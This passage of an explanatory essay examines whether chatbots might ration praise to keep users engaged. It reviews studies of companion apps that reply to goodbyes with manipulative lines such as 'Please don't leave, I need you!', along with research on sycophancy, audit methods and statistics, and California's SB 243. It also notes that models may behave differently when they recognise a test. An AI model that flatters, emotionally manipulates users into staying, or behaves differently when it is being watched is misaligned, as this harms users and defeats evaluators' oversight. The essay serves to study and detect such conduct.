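A more tentative comparison found that people who already felt close to AI companions got more caring replies and less advice when they asked for help. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced in training. But the groups were small, and people who feel close to a chatbot probably also write to it differently, which could explain the different replies.

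The method can't reveal a motive either. Chu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a set of rewards that would explain it. They point out that these aren't necessarily the rewards the company used in training.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, provides the clearest evidence of commercial chatbots responding to signs that a user is leaving. The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps. After four exchanges the user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two coders classified the app's reply.

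On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies tried to manipulate the user into staying. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. (One version of the abstract gives 43 per cent of "1,200 real farewells". The counts for each app add up to 374 out of 1,000 on the five apps, and GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations.)

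To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either politely or with one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

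| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
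| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used two tactics. The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3 per cent and wasn't tested on people.)

Every manipulative line kept people longer than the polite one, but none worked by being enjoyable. The promise of one more thing worked through curiosity, which showed in the later messages of everyone in that group whose messages the researchers read. Anger led people to send more messages after all five lines but not to stay longer, presumably because they were telling the chatbot off. Guilt didn't explain any of the effects. Across the five groups, three quarters of the people who kept writing said again that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were simply being polite. The curiosity line was as effective after five minutes of conversation as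 after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a relationship.

That line also didn't hurt the imaginary company's ratings, whereas pleading and grabbing made people want to quit. But according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, a later summary of the research, curiosity was less effective on people who perceived an intent to manipulate them. Rationed approval would probably be less effective on them too, because it also depends on users believing that the assistant means what it says.

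#### How close is this to rationing?

One component of rationed approval is replying differently when the user is leaving. This explains why the rationing assistant's last two columns look unusual in the ten-essay example. Software can also easily detect when a user says goodbye. Users did so in 23 per cent of real chats on Cleverbot and 12 per cent on Flourish, and in more than half of the longest ones.

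The research doesn't show the other components of rationing. An app that rations warmth must be sparing with it before the goodbye, but the researchers classified only the final reply. Companion apps may well be affectionate throughout and clingy at the end. Much of what they produced at the end, such as grabbing the user's arm, wasn't approval, though "I need you" does flatter the user a little. The experiments also measured only extra minutes in a conversation that was already ending, so they can't show whether anybody came back the next day.

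It is also unclear why the apps behave like this. Flourish sold no premium features and gave no manipulative replies, which suggests that the other apps have a commercial motive. A company that tests versions for session length would tend to keep a clingy one. But on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and a melodramatic character may cling because its writer, or the fiction in the model's training text, made it melodramatic. Six apps are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

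### What steady flattery already achieves

A company has a reason to ration approval only if doing so would bring users back more than constant approval does. So far, experiments on flattering chatbots suggest that constant approval works rather well.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user wrong. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends.

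The 2025 preprint of the paper also reports that people's stated likelihood of using the model again for similar questions was 13 per cent higher after flattery. But the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared flattery with condemnation. An honest chatbot, or one that was supportive only some of the time, might have brought people back more often than either. People were also predicting their own behaviour after a single conversation.

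Two of the smaller findings matter more for rationing. In one experiment, people read the same reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and the label made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their judgement. This supports one of the conditions for rationing, that approval still has some effect when it comes from a machine. But the preprint also reports that people called the flattering chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. Rationing was supposed to help an assistant mainly by making its praise look like honest judgement. If a flatterer's praise looks honest too, at least within one conversation, an assistant has less to gain by withholding praise.

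Over time, users might see through a chatbot's flattery or get bored with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Every other day, people discussed a personal matter with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no chatbot. People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster over the three weeks than it did with the neutral one. Most other reactions stayed flat or declined slightly.

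Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that the appeal of a warm chatbot faded over a month. Both results can be true, because being agreed with isn't the same as being greeted warmly, and Kirk's participants rated how engaging the chatbot was, not how well it understood them. Still, there is no sign here that constant affirmation loses its appeal, which removes one of the better reasons to expect an algorithm to interrupt it.

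When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. The other 45.4 per cent preferred a less affirming style, so a company could gain by matching the style to the user. That is again targeting, and it doesn't require unpredictable approval. However, users of the affirming chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

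The largest of these trials by number of messages is a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 per person per day. The researchers assigned people different kinds of conversation topics and tracked four outcomes, including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

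None of these experiments included a chatbot whose approval was unpredictable. Adding one to a design like Ibrahim's would have cost little, and we would have learned more about rationing from it than from the rest of this literature.

### Variation that nobody planned

An assistant's approval can vary even if nobody trained or designed it to. Language models normally choose each word partly at random from a list of likely ones, so the same essay can get a warm reply one day and a lukewarm one the next. If an assistant has a 60 per cent chance of praising any middling essay, a user who submits five of them has about a 91 per cent chance of getting a mixture of verdicts (1 − 0.6^5 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.912).

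Many chatbots also let users ask for another reply to the same message. If a quarter of the replies to an essay praise it, a user who keeps asking until praise appears will need four attempts on average. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule, called random-ratio. However, the user will have seen the assistant give different verdicts on the same essay, so it would be hard to keep treating the praise as a judgement.

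Memory is another source. *PersistBench* (2026) compared five models' replies to 200 messages with and without stored memories about the user. Sycophancy was much less common without the memories, but still appeared in about 30 per cent of cases. The model that judged the replies could see the memories either way, which may have inflated that figure. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found more sycophancy when models had information from past interactions, but couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly.

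*Recalling Too Well* (2026) explains that memory software extracts snippets from old conversations and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new one. The warmth of a reply could therefore depend on which snippets the software finds. If it missed last month's chat about a user's novel, the user's new essay might get a cooler reply, and the user would have no way of knowing why. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models given information about the user offered more emotional validation and hedged more in reply to open-ended questions, but were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

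Updates cause larger and rarer changes. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and describe how model updates unsettled relationships that people had come to rely on. De Freitas and colleagues mention that some users of the companion app Replika reacted with something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play. These cases show attachment, but they don't look much like an intermittent reward schedule. An update changes the chatbot's manner for everyone at once, and the change lasts, so the nearest laboratory equivalent is a reward that stops.

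Users who pick a different personality setting also get a different amount of warmth, but they know why. The same is true when they switch characters on Character.AI. For the one kind of distress on which Chu and colleagues had enough data, replies varied more between conversations on Character.AI than on GPT-4.1 or Replika. This is unsurprising, since the Character.AI conversations involved 112 different characters.

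Users find safety measures harder to predict. Someone who gets sympathy one evening may get a helpline number the next, after describing the same trouble in slightly stronger words. If that feels like rejection, they might learn to leave out the words that triggered it. The chatbot's warmth would then be more predictable, but the safety measure would be less useful.

Accidental variation in an assistant's approval could, in principle, act on people like an intermittent reward schedule. A pigeon's pecking doesn't depend on whether a psychologist set the schedule or the feeder is faulty, so if unpredictable approval from a machine keeps people coming back, accidental unpredictability should too. The size of any effect is unknown, since nobody has measured how much a commercial assistant's praise varies by accident. The variation would become rationed approval only if a company kept it for the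 sake of usage.

### The dispute over addiction

Some design researchers class unpredictable replies as an addictive feature of chatbots, by analogy with slot machines. They describe interfaces and reason from what is known about other rewards. Their work doesn't compare users of predictable and unpredictable chatbots, so it offers a hypothesis but no evidence about effects.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how users perceive manipulative chatbot replies, but not how they behave afterwards. They sorted manipulative behaviour into 11 kinds, some of them meant to prolong use, and showed 34 people a manipulative and a neutral reply for each. People readily spotted faked authority and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery or took it for ordinary chatbot manners, and a few preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or fun. If people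 overlook flattery even with a neutral reply for comparison, they would probably overlook a pattern of rationed approval spread over weeks of replies.

Sceptics doubt that people become addicted to chatbots at all. A 2026 review of 12 studies found that none had demonstrated true attachment or behavioural addiction to chatbots or robots. The review mainly shows how little research there is, since it covers few studies and companions of the current kind are only a few years old. But it is a fair objection to treating chatbot addiction as an established fact and then looking for the reward schedule that must have caused it.

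People often use chatbots heavily because they lack other support. Several of Vecchione's participants kept using a chatbot despite worrying about becoming dependent on it. They explained that they couldn't afford therapy, had lost their insurance or didn't want to burden friends. One couldn't pay $200 for therapy, while a chatbot subscription costs about $20 a month. Some participants did describe dependence, but all 18 were already regular users when the study began, so it can't show how common dependence is. People with nowhere else to turn will tolerate a lot from a chatbot, whether its approval is constant, erratic or absent.

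The argument about addiction also matters less to this question than either side tends to assume. A company would profit from rationing even if it brought users back only slightly more often, as in the praise model. No clinician would call that addiction, and a study designed to diagnose addiction wouldn't detect it.

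## How could rationed approval be detected?

The missing study would give an assistant the same essay twice, once from a user who seems settled and once from a user who seems about to leave, and compare the praise. By repeating this with many essays, an auditor could estimate:

effect of leaving = P(praise, given this essay and a user about to leave) − P(praise, given this essay and a settled user)

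In the ten-essay example, the rationing assistant praised all four essays that came with a sign that the user might leave and one of the other six, a difference of 83 percentage points. For the honest, flattering and random assistants, the difference was zero. The comparison is fair because half the essays in each group were strong and half were weak.

Instead of varying whether the user is leaving, the auditor can vary any other fact about the user's state or history, such as a long absence or a recent run of praise. It helps to estimate the effect separately for strong and weak essays. If an assistant gave departing users more praise for weak essays and less for strong ones, the two effects might cancel out in an overall average.

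An effect like this would meet only the first condition for rationed approval, that approval varies more than differences in quality can explain. It is harder to establish whether the variation raises engagement and whether it persists for that reason.

### Why ordinary sycophancy tests miss it

Most sycophancy tests count undeserved approval and report an average. On the ten essays, the flatterer gives undeserved praise five times and the rationing assistant twice, so rationing looks like an improvement. The random assistant also scores two. Vennemeyer and colleagues' praise measure also misses withheld praise, because it treats any shortfall as zero. That makes sense for measuring flattery, but the rationing assistant wouldn't be marked down for failing to praise two strong essays.

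Averages also hide effects on small groups. If an assistant raised its praise for departing users by 15 points, but did so for only 2 per cent of people, the average effect would be 0.3 points. Standard benchmarks likewise failed to detect the harmful behaviour of a therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. Adding safety training improved some of their models' benchmark scores without making that chatbot much less harmful.

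Tests that send a single message to a fresh account also give the assistant no earlier praise or absence by the user to respond to. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* describes a study of how context changes replies. The researchers collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, then asked five models about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30 per cent of replies. A memory profile of the student raised this by 45 percentage points. For GPT 5.1, neither a memory profile nor the full conversation history made a significant difference, so the accuracy of a test on a fresh account can depend heavily on the assistant.

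### Building an audit from outside

An outside auditor can only send messages and read replies, which researchers call a black-box audit. The auditor needs essays of known quality, and the study by Tan and colleagues is a good example to follow because they changed only the description of the student. When they repeated the analysis with fewer of their 600 essays, the words that distinguished feedback to one kind of student from feedback to another were already fairly stable at 300.

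Essays of middling quality are the most useful for detecting rationed approval. If an assistant praises a brilliant essay every time, it can't praise it more often when the user seems about to leave.

The auditor then replays the same conversation with one feature changed. Each change needs a matched control, because extra text of any kind can affect a reply. In the study of the 38 students, putting unrelated conversations before the question raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

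| Change | Matched control | Innocent explanation for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| "I might stop after this one" | "I might make tea after this one" | The assistant is being polite about a goodbye |
| Three weeks since the last visit | One day since the last visit | It is welcoming the user back |
| Three warm replies just before | Three neutral replies just before | It is copying its earlier tone |
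| "I'm thinking of cancelling my subscription" | "I'm thinking of changing my email address" | It is responding to a dissatisfied customer |

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* offers a partial template, but its conversations differed from one another before the goodbye. Those differences are fine when counting manipulative replies, but they add noise when comparing praise for the same essay.

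Many companies sell access to their models through a programming interface, where the auditor can supply the entire earlier conversation, including the assistant's side, so that the two versions are identical up to the change. But the interface may leave out the app's own system prompt and memory, the parts most likely to contain a retention feature. A thorough audit would use both the interface and the app, and alternate the two versions throughout each day in case the company changed the assistant during the audit.

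#### Scoring without knowing the condition

Whoever scores the praise shouldn't know which users seemed about to leave, whereas the judge in *PersistBench* could see users' memories. Before scoring, someone else should remove goodbyes and any mention of leaving from the replies, then shuffle them. Otherwise, a line like "Come back soon!" would reveal which users seemed about to leave, and the scorer might also count it as praise.

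Scoring praise sentence by sentence seems to identify excessive praise better than asking a language model for an overall impression. Vennemeyer and colleagues had a model label each sentence as praising the person, the process, the outcome or nothing, and rate the strength of any praise. They compared the methods on pairs of replies, one with praise that people had judged excessive and one with praise they had judged acceptable. The full sentence-based method ranked the excessive reply higher 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a language model asked for an overall judgement.

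Random scoring mistakes make a real effect look smaller. If the scorer misses praise in 10 per cent of the replies that contain it and finds praise in 10 per cent of those that don't, a true rise in praise from 50 to 65 per cent of replies will look like a rise from 50 to 62 per cent.

#### Fresh accounts and remembered users

To find out whether memory matters, the auditor needs four groups: fresh accounts and accounts with memory, each with and without the sign that the user is leaving. Suppose memory raises praise from 50 to 60 per cent whether or not the user is leaving. The assistant is then flattering remembered users more, but not because they are leaving. If praise instead rises to 65 per cent only when a remembered user is leaving, the assistant is combining what it has stored about the user with the sign that they are leaving.

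Using memory is sometimes desirable, so *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of sycophancy in assistants with memory, checks whether an assistant suppresses memories when it should and uses them to personalise replies when it should. PersistBench includes 100 cases in which memory ought to help, so that a model can't score well by ignoring everything it has stored. An audit of praise could include similar cases, such as one in which the assistant should remember that the writer is nine years old.

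### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose an assistant praises 50 of 100 essays from settled users and 65 of 100 from users about to leave. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by luck, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.069

Dividing the 0.15 difference by 0.069 gives a z-score of about 2.2, which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time.

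An auditor who planned for 100 conversations in each group would still be taking a gamble. If the true rates are 50 and 65 per cent, only about 58 per cent of such audits will cross the threshold. Auditors usually aim for at least 80 per cent, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. This requires:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167 conversations per group

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation and can run simulations when the results aren't independent. The number needed depends heavily on the design.

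| What the auditor wants to do | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 50 to 65 per cent | 167 |
| Detect it when the scorer misreads 10 per cent of replies | 265 |
| Detect it using the same essays in both groups | 104 |
| Show that it happens with memory but not without (four groups) | 341 |
| Show that any difference is smaller than 5 points | 1,713 |

Using the same essays in both groups makes a difference in praise easier to detect, because differences between essays cancel out. The figure of 104 assumes that, when users are settled, the assistant praises half the essays 20 per cent of the time and the other half 80 per cent of the time, and that both rates rise by 15 percentage points when users are leaving. Repeating each conversation also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions, in which averaging several answers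 to each question reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

But the auditor still needs more essays, because ten rewordings of one essay give a lot of information about that essay and little about others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each question and all its rewordings as a single unit. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the standard error here were too small by that much, the correct z-score would be between 0.9 and 1.3 instead of 2.2, which would be unremarkable.

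That paper also describes useful checks. A null test compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions and should find no difference. A positive control is a case with a known effect. For example, an auditor could instruct an assistant to be warmer to departing users and confirm that the audit detects the added warmth.

The last row of the table shows why clearing an assistant of suspicion takes a large audit. A small audit that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. To conclude that any difference is negligible, the auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as negligible and then run enough conversations to rule out anything larger.

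### Chance, streaks and false alarms

An assistant's feedback can vary even when nothing about the user has changed. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, found that some students got detailed explanations while others with identical wrong answers didn't. To measure this chance variation, an auditor can send the same conversation 20 times. If only ten replies contain praise, the difference can't be due to the essay or the user's history.

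It is harder to tell whether earlier praise affects later praise. Where possible, the auditor should write the conversation history, with three warm replies in some conversations and three neutral ones in others. If only ordinary app sessions are available, the auditor can check how often one praised essay follows another, but the result can be misleading.

Suppose an assistant flips a fair coin to decide whether to praise each of three essays. Eight sequences are equally likely. In two of them, neither of the first two essays is praised, so no essay follows a praised one. For each of the other six, take the essays that come right after a praised one and calculate the share that are also praised. The shares are 0, 0, 0, ½, 1 and 1, which average 42 per cent, although the true chance is always 50 per cent. An auditor who averaged sessions this way would think the assistant was less likely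 to praise an essay after praising the one before, which is what one might expect of rationing.

*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) proved that this bias exists and showed that it had affected a famous study of basketball players' scoring streaks. Correcting for it reversed the study's conclusion. The bias generally shrinks in longer sequences but grows when researchers look at what follows longer streaks.

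Counting all the sessions together gives the correct 50 per cent here, but can mislead when users differ. Strong writers will be praised more often than weak ones, so praise will seem to lead to more praise. A better method is to put each user's essays in random order, then shuffle the recorded verdicts within each session thousands of times and see whether the real order is unusual. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) develops formal tests for streaks and examines how likely they are to detect real ones.

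Whether warm replies tend to follow other warm replies or cooler ones offers a clue to the cause. Language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns, as Meta found with emojis, so warm replies may follow warm replies without any rationing. An assistant that had learned to stop users getting tired of praise would instead follow warm replies with cooler ones. A strict rhythm would be easier to recognise, because an assistant that praises a third of essays at random will produce a perfect every-third-essay pattern across 12 essays only about once in 700 sessions.

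Praise that has no trigger or regular timing is the hardest case, because no black-box audit could tell whether the pattern was accidental or a company had kept it for its effect.

#### Testing many things at once

An audit of four cues on five assistants, with and without memory, involves 40 tests. Even if no assistant responds to any cue, about two tests should cross the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 per cent (1 − 0.95^40).

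The evalci library includes two standard corrections for running many tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With 40 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00125, so the earlier result of about 0.03 wouldn't count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. Auditors can also rerun any striking result on new essays, which takes little work and is easier to explain to the public than an adjusted p-value.

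### What a company could check

A company can examine the training that produced the replies. It could start by having the reward model score a warm and a cool reply to the same essay in two conversations, one with a settled user and one with a user about to leave.

Suppose the warm reply scores 0.5 points higher than the cool one when the user is settled and 1.5 points higher when the user is leaving. By the formula given earlier, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the warm reply 62 per cent of the time when the user is settled and 82 per cent when the user is leaving. The gap is larger when the user is leaving, but the warm reply scores higher in both cases, so training would still tend to produce constant flattery. For this reward model to encourage rationing, the cool reply would have to score higher at least some of the time when users are settled. If the company trains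 on later behaviour, it should repeat the test on whatever model predicts that behaviour.

A high score for rationing shows only that training could reward it. The company would still need to look at the assistant's replies to see whether it pursues the incentive, in Krueger and colleagues' terms.

The developer could also run the black-box audit on every candidate version, including those it rejected. With five candidates per A/B test, the one that rationed approval most would win by luck one time in five, and would do so in two successive tests one time in 25. But candidates differ in many ways, so even a long run of such wins might be due to another trait that tends to accompany rationing.

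Usage logs could show whether patterns of praise are linked to return visits, but combining different kinds of users can give misleading results. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), one group of simulated learners repeated its last choice 2.5 per cent of the time and another 92.5 per cent. The first group also earned higher rewards, so when the researchers combined the groups, reward seemed to make learners switch. Similarly, a company's casual users might submit better essays than its devoted ones and so receive more praise. In the combined logs, praise would then seem to drive people away.

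The assistant's replies to the same message vary randomly, so the company could rerun logged messages many times to find those that get praise about half the time. For these messages, whether a particular user got praise was mostly luck. Among users who sent ten such messages and got praise for five, the company could compare those whose praise came in clumps with those whose praise came at regular intervals. Both groups would have had the same amount of praise, so a difference in return visits would suggest that the timing of praise affected whether users came back.

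Williams and colleagues note another advantage of inside access. A model may misbehave only in situations like those in its training data, and usually only its developer has those examples. An outside auditor could test dozens of farewells without producing the kind of conversation in which the assistant had learned to change its praise.

### Finding praise inside a model

Researchers who can open up a model can also look for praise in its internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, averaged these numbers over examples with praise and subtracted the average over examples without it:

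praise direction = average activity with praise − average activity without praise

They did the same for agreement with users' true claims and agreement with users' false claims. In one model, Qwen3-30B, praise was easy to distinguish by the eighth layer, and its direction had little in common with the directions for either kind of agreement. The two kinds of agreement looked almost the same in the early layers and separated only later.

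The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity while it was writing. In Qwen3-30B, adding the praise direction changed how often the model praised by 9.3 percentage points on average across layers, and changed either kind of agreement by at most about 0.4. In a smaller Llama model, the praise direction affected agreement more, and the figures were 38.8 and 7.9 points. Reducing a model's tendency to agree with false claims therefore needn't reduce its praise, and a low score for sycophantic agreement is weak evidence of whether it rations approval.

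This method didn't separate deserved from undeserved praise, and the researchers created their examples by inserting praise into simple answers. By itself, it mainly detects that a model is praising someone, which a reader can usually see from the reply. An auditor could learn more by adding a sign that the user is about to leave and checking whether activity in the praise direction rises before the model starts to write. If suppressing the model's internal signal that the user is leaving then removed the extra praise, the auditor would know that the signal had caused it.

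Such detectors may need rebuilding for each model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained detectors to recognise when a model gave in to a user on a factual question, then tested them on matters of opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.91 in Google's Gemma 3 but only 0.61 in Meta's Llama 3.1. A detector trained on praise of essays might likewise fail to recognise warmth in a companion app.

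### Looking for manipulation in users' choices

It might be possible to detect rationing by studying how users behave, without examining any praise. Two 2026 papers by George, Iyer and colleagues, both titled *Attractor Inversion*, propose something like this. The researchers studied two of the tasks in which Dezfouli and colleagues had trained algorithms to steer people: choosing between two options, and responding to some signals but not others.

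Researchers fitted a very small neural network to people's choices. It carries only four numbers from one choice to the next, which makes it easier to understand than a large network. If the researchers repeatedly feed it the same event, such as choosing the first option and getting no reward, its prediction settles at a value called a fixed point, which estimates how someone would eventually choose if that event kept happening.

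The fixed point after an unrewarded choice of the first option was −0.24 with ordinary rewards and +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards (p < 0.001). If these values are log-odds of choosing that option again, people went from slightly avoiding it after an unrewarded choice (a 44 per cent chance of repeating it) to usually repeating it (75 per cent). The fixed points for rewarded choices didn't change significantly (p = 0.396).

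In the second task, the fixed point for signals that called for holding back moved from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013), while the fixed point for signals that called for a response split into several unstable points. People's behaviour before any manipulation also predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60, or about 36 per cent of the variation between people.

George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's records and raising an alarm if the fixed point for unrewarded choices moves outside its normal range. This is appealing for detecting rationed approval, because returning after a cool reply is a kind of persistence without reward. But the two versions of *Attractor Inversion* describe their main finding differently. In one, adversaries reshape the whole pattern of people's decisions, while in the other they change specific parts and leave the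 rest alone. The fixed points for rewarded choices did not change, which fits the second description better.

A clear difference between groups also doesn't guarantee a good test for individuals. Suppose 1 per cent of users are being manipulated, and a test correctly flags 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85 per cent of the flags would be false.

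The method would also be hard to transfer to chatbots. In the laboratory, people make many choices in a few minutes and the computer records each reward. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, note that research with networks of this general kind has mostly used simple tasks such as choosing between two options. A chatbot user may decide only once a day whether to return, and the records don't show which replies felt rewarding. Auditors would also need to know how people behave with an assistant that doesn't manipulate them, which may be hard to find. Even then, an unusual fixed point might reflect a change in the user's life or a non-manipulative change in the assistant.

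### Good coaching and personal requests

A good coach also encourages people who are about to give up, so finding that an assistant gives more approval to users who are about to leave doesn't prove that anything is wrong. It would help to test discouragement and leaving separately. One user might write, "I'm finding this really hard, but I've got all evening", and another, "I'm enjoying this, but my train leaves in five minutes." A coach has a reason to encourage the first, whereas an assistant that has learned to stop people leaving has a reason to give the second more approval. The test isn't perfect, because discouraged people are more likely to leave, and an assistant could learn to encourage them just to keep them there.

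The content of the praise provides further evidence. A coach can praise the effort that went into a weak essay without calling the essay strong. Vennemeyer's labels make it possible to count praise for effort and praise for outcomes separately, and most of the excess praise was for outcomes. Praising effort more when a user is discouraged looks like ordinary kindness if the verdict on the essay stays the same, but improving the verdict because the user has to leave is hard to defend.

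Personal details such as age can change how much praise someone deserves, so the auditor should keep the person the same and change only details relevant to retention, such as the time since their last visit. Subtle hints may not reveal an effect. Tan and colleagues found that names associated with a race or gender changed feedback less consistently than explicit descriptions did.

Tests also need to account for users who ask for tough feedback. An assistant that remembers such a request will rightly praise that user less than others, so comparing users could make an obedient assistant look as if it were withholding approval. If both versions of the conversation include the request, the feedback should be equally tough whether the user is settled or about to leave. An assistant that softens its feedback when the user is about to leave has stopped following the request.

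### Assistants that recognise a test

A language model might suspect that ten neat essays followed by "I might stop here" are a test. If it behaves differently when it detects a test, the audit won't show how it treats ordinary users. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general difficulty that researchers have to convince a model that oversight has changed before they can compare what it does with and without oversight.

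The post mentions editing a model's written reasoning instead of retraining the model, which would take more resources. To test this for praise, a researcher could insert a sentence such as "this user is about to leave" into the reasoning and see how the reply changed. This wouldn't work if the model never put the relevant reasoning into words.

An audit could use real conversations, which are harder for an assistant to recognise as tests. When volunteers submit their own essays, their browsers could randomly add or remove a sign that they might leave, and teachers could grade the essays afterwards. The essays would vary more than in a laboratory, so the audit would need more of them, but the random assignment would keep the comparison fair.

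### From a pattern to a reason

If an audit finds that an assistant praises people more when they are leaving, the assistant might have learned this from training text, since people often say something nice as they part. A company could check by running the same audit on saved copies of the model from earlier in its training. If the pattern was there before any training on users' reactions, that training didn't create it, though it could still have preserved or strengthened it.

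A stronger test would be to train two assistants the same way, except that only one is rewarded for return visits. If only that assistant developed the pattern, the reward would be the likely cause. This would be expensive with a large model, though a company might learn something from smaller ones. If the pattern instead arose because the company chose between versions of the assistant, the evidence would be in its test results and launch decisions.

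Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) addresses the related problem that a model that aims to please whoever grades it behaves identically to one that aims at the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing program that seemed to have learned to collect a coin but had only learned to run right, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level.

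To separate the two motives, the researchers trained models further on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards. A similar test for praise could train one copy of an assistant on documents saying that its developer rewards return visits, and another on documents saying that it rewards accurate marking. If the first copy then became warmer to departing users, that would suggest it was adjusting its praise to earn reward. If neither changed, the assistant might still ration approval, because a habit that survived from one version to the next needn't involve any belief about what the developer wants.

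## What do laws and design choices do about it?

In 2025 California came close to banning a practice much like rationed approval. Early versions of Senate Bill 243, State Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Legislators deleted those words less than six weeks before the governor signed the bill.

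### The clause California deleted

The clause at first protected only minors, according to the successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). By late March it protected users of any age, but only from companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The same sentence required companies to stop chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

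California's pediatricians specifically supported the clause. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, they argued that "variable reward" mechanisms had long raised engagement in other digital products, often harming mental health. This is the familiar argument by analogy, since the incidents that built support for the bill were suicides and cases of emotional dependence, and none of them depended on the timing of rewards.

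The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, attacked the clause on free-speech grounds. American courts uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the government has a compelling purpose and uses the least restrictive means of achieving it. The EFF doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify a rule covering every user, including adults. Under the test that the committee's analysis describes, the clause would be content-based even if it were defended as a rule about timing, because an official would have to read a message to decide whether it was a reward.

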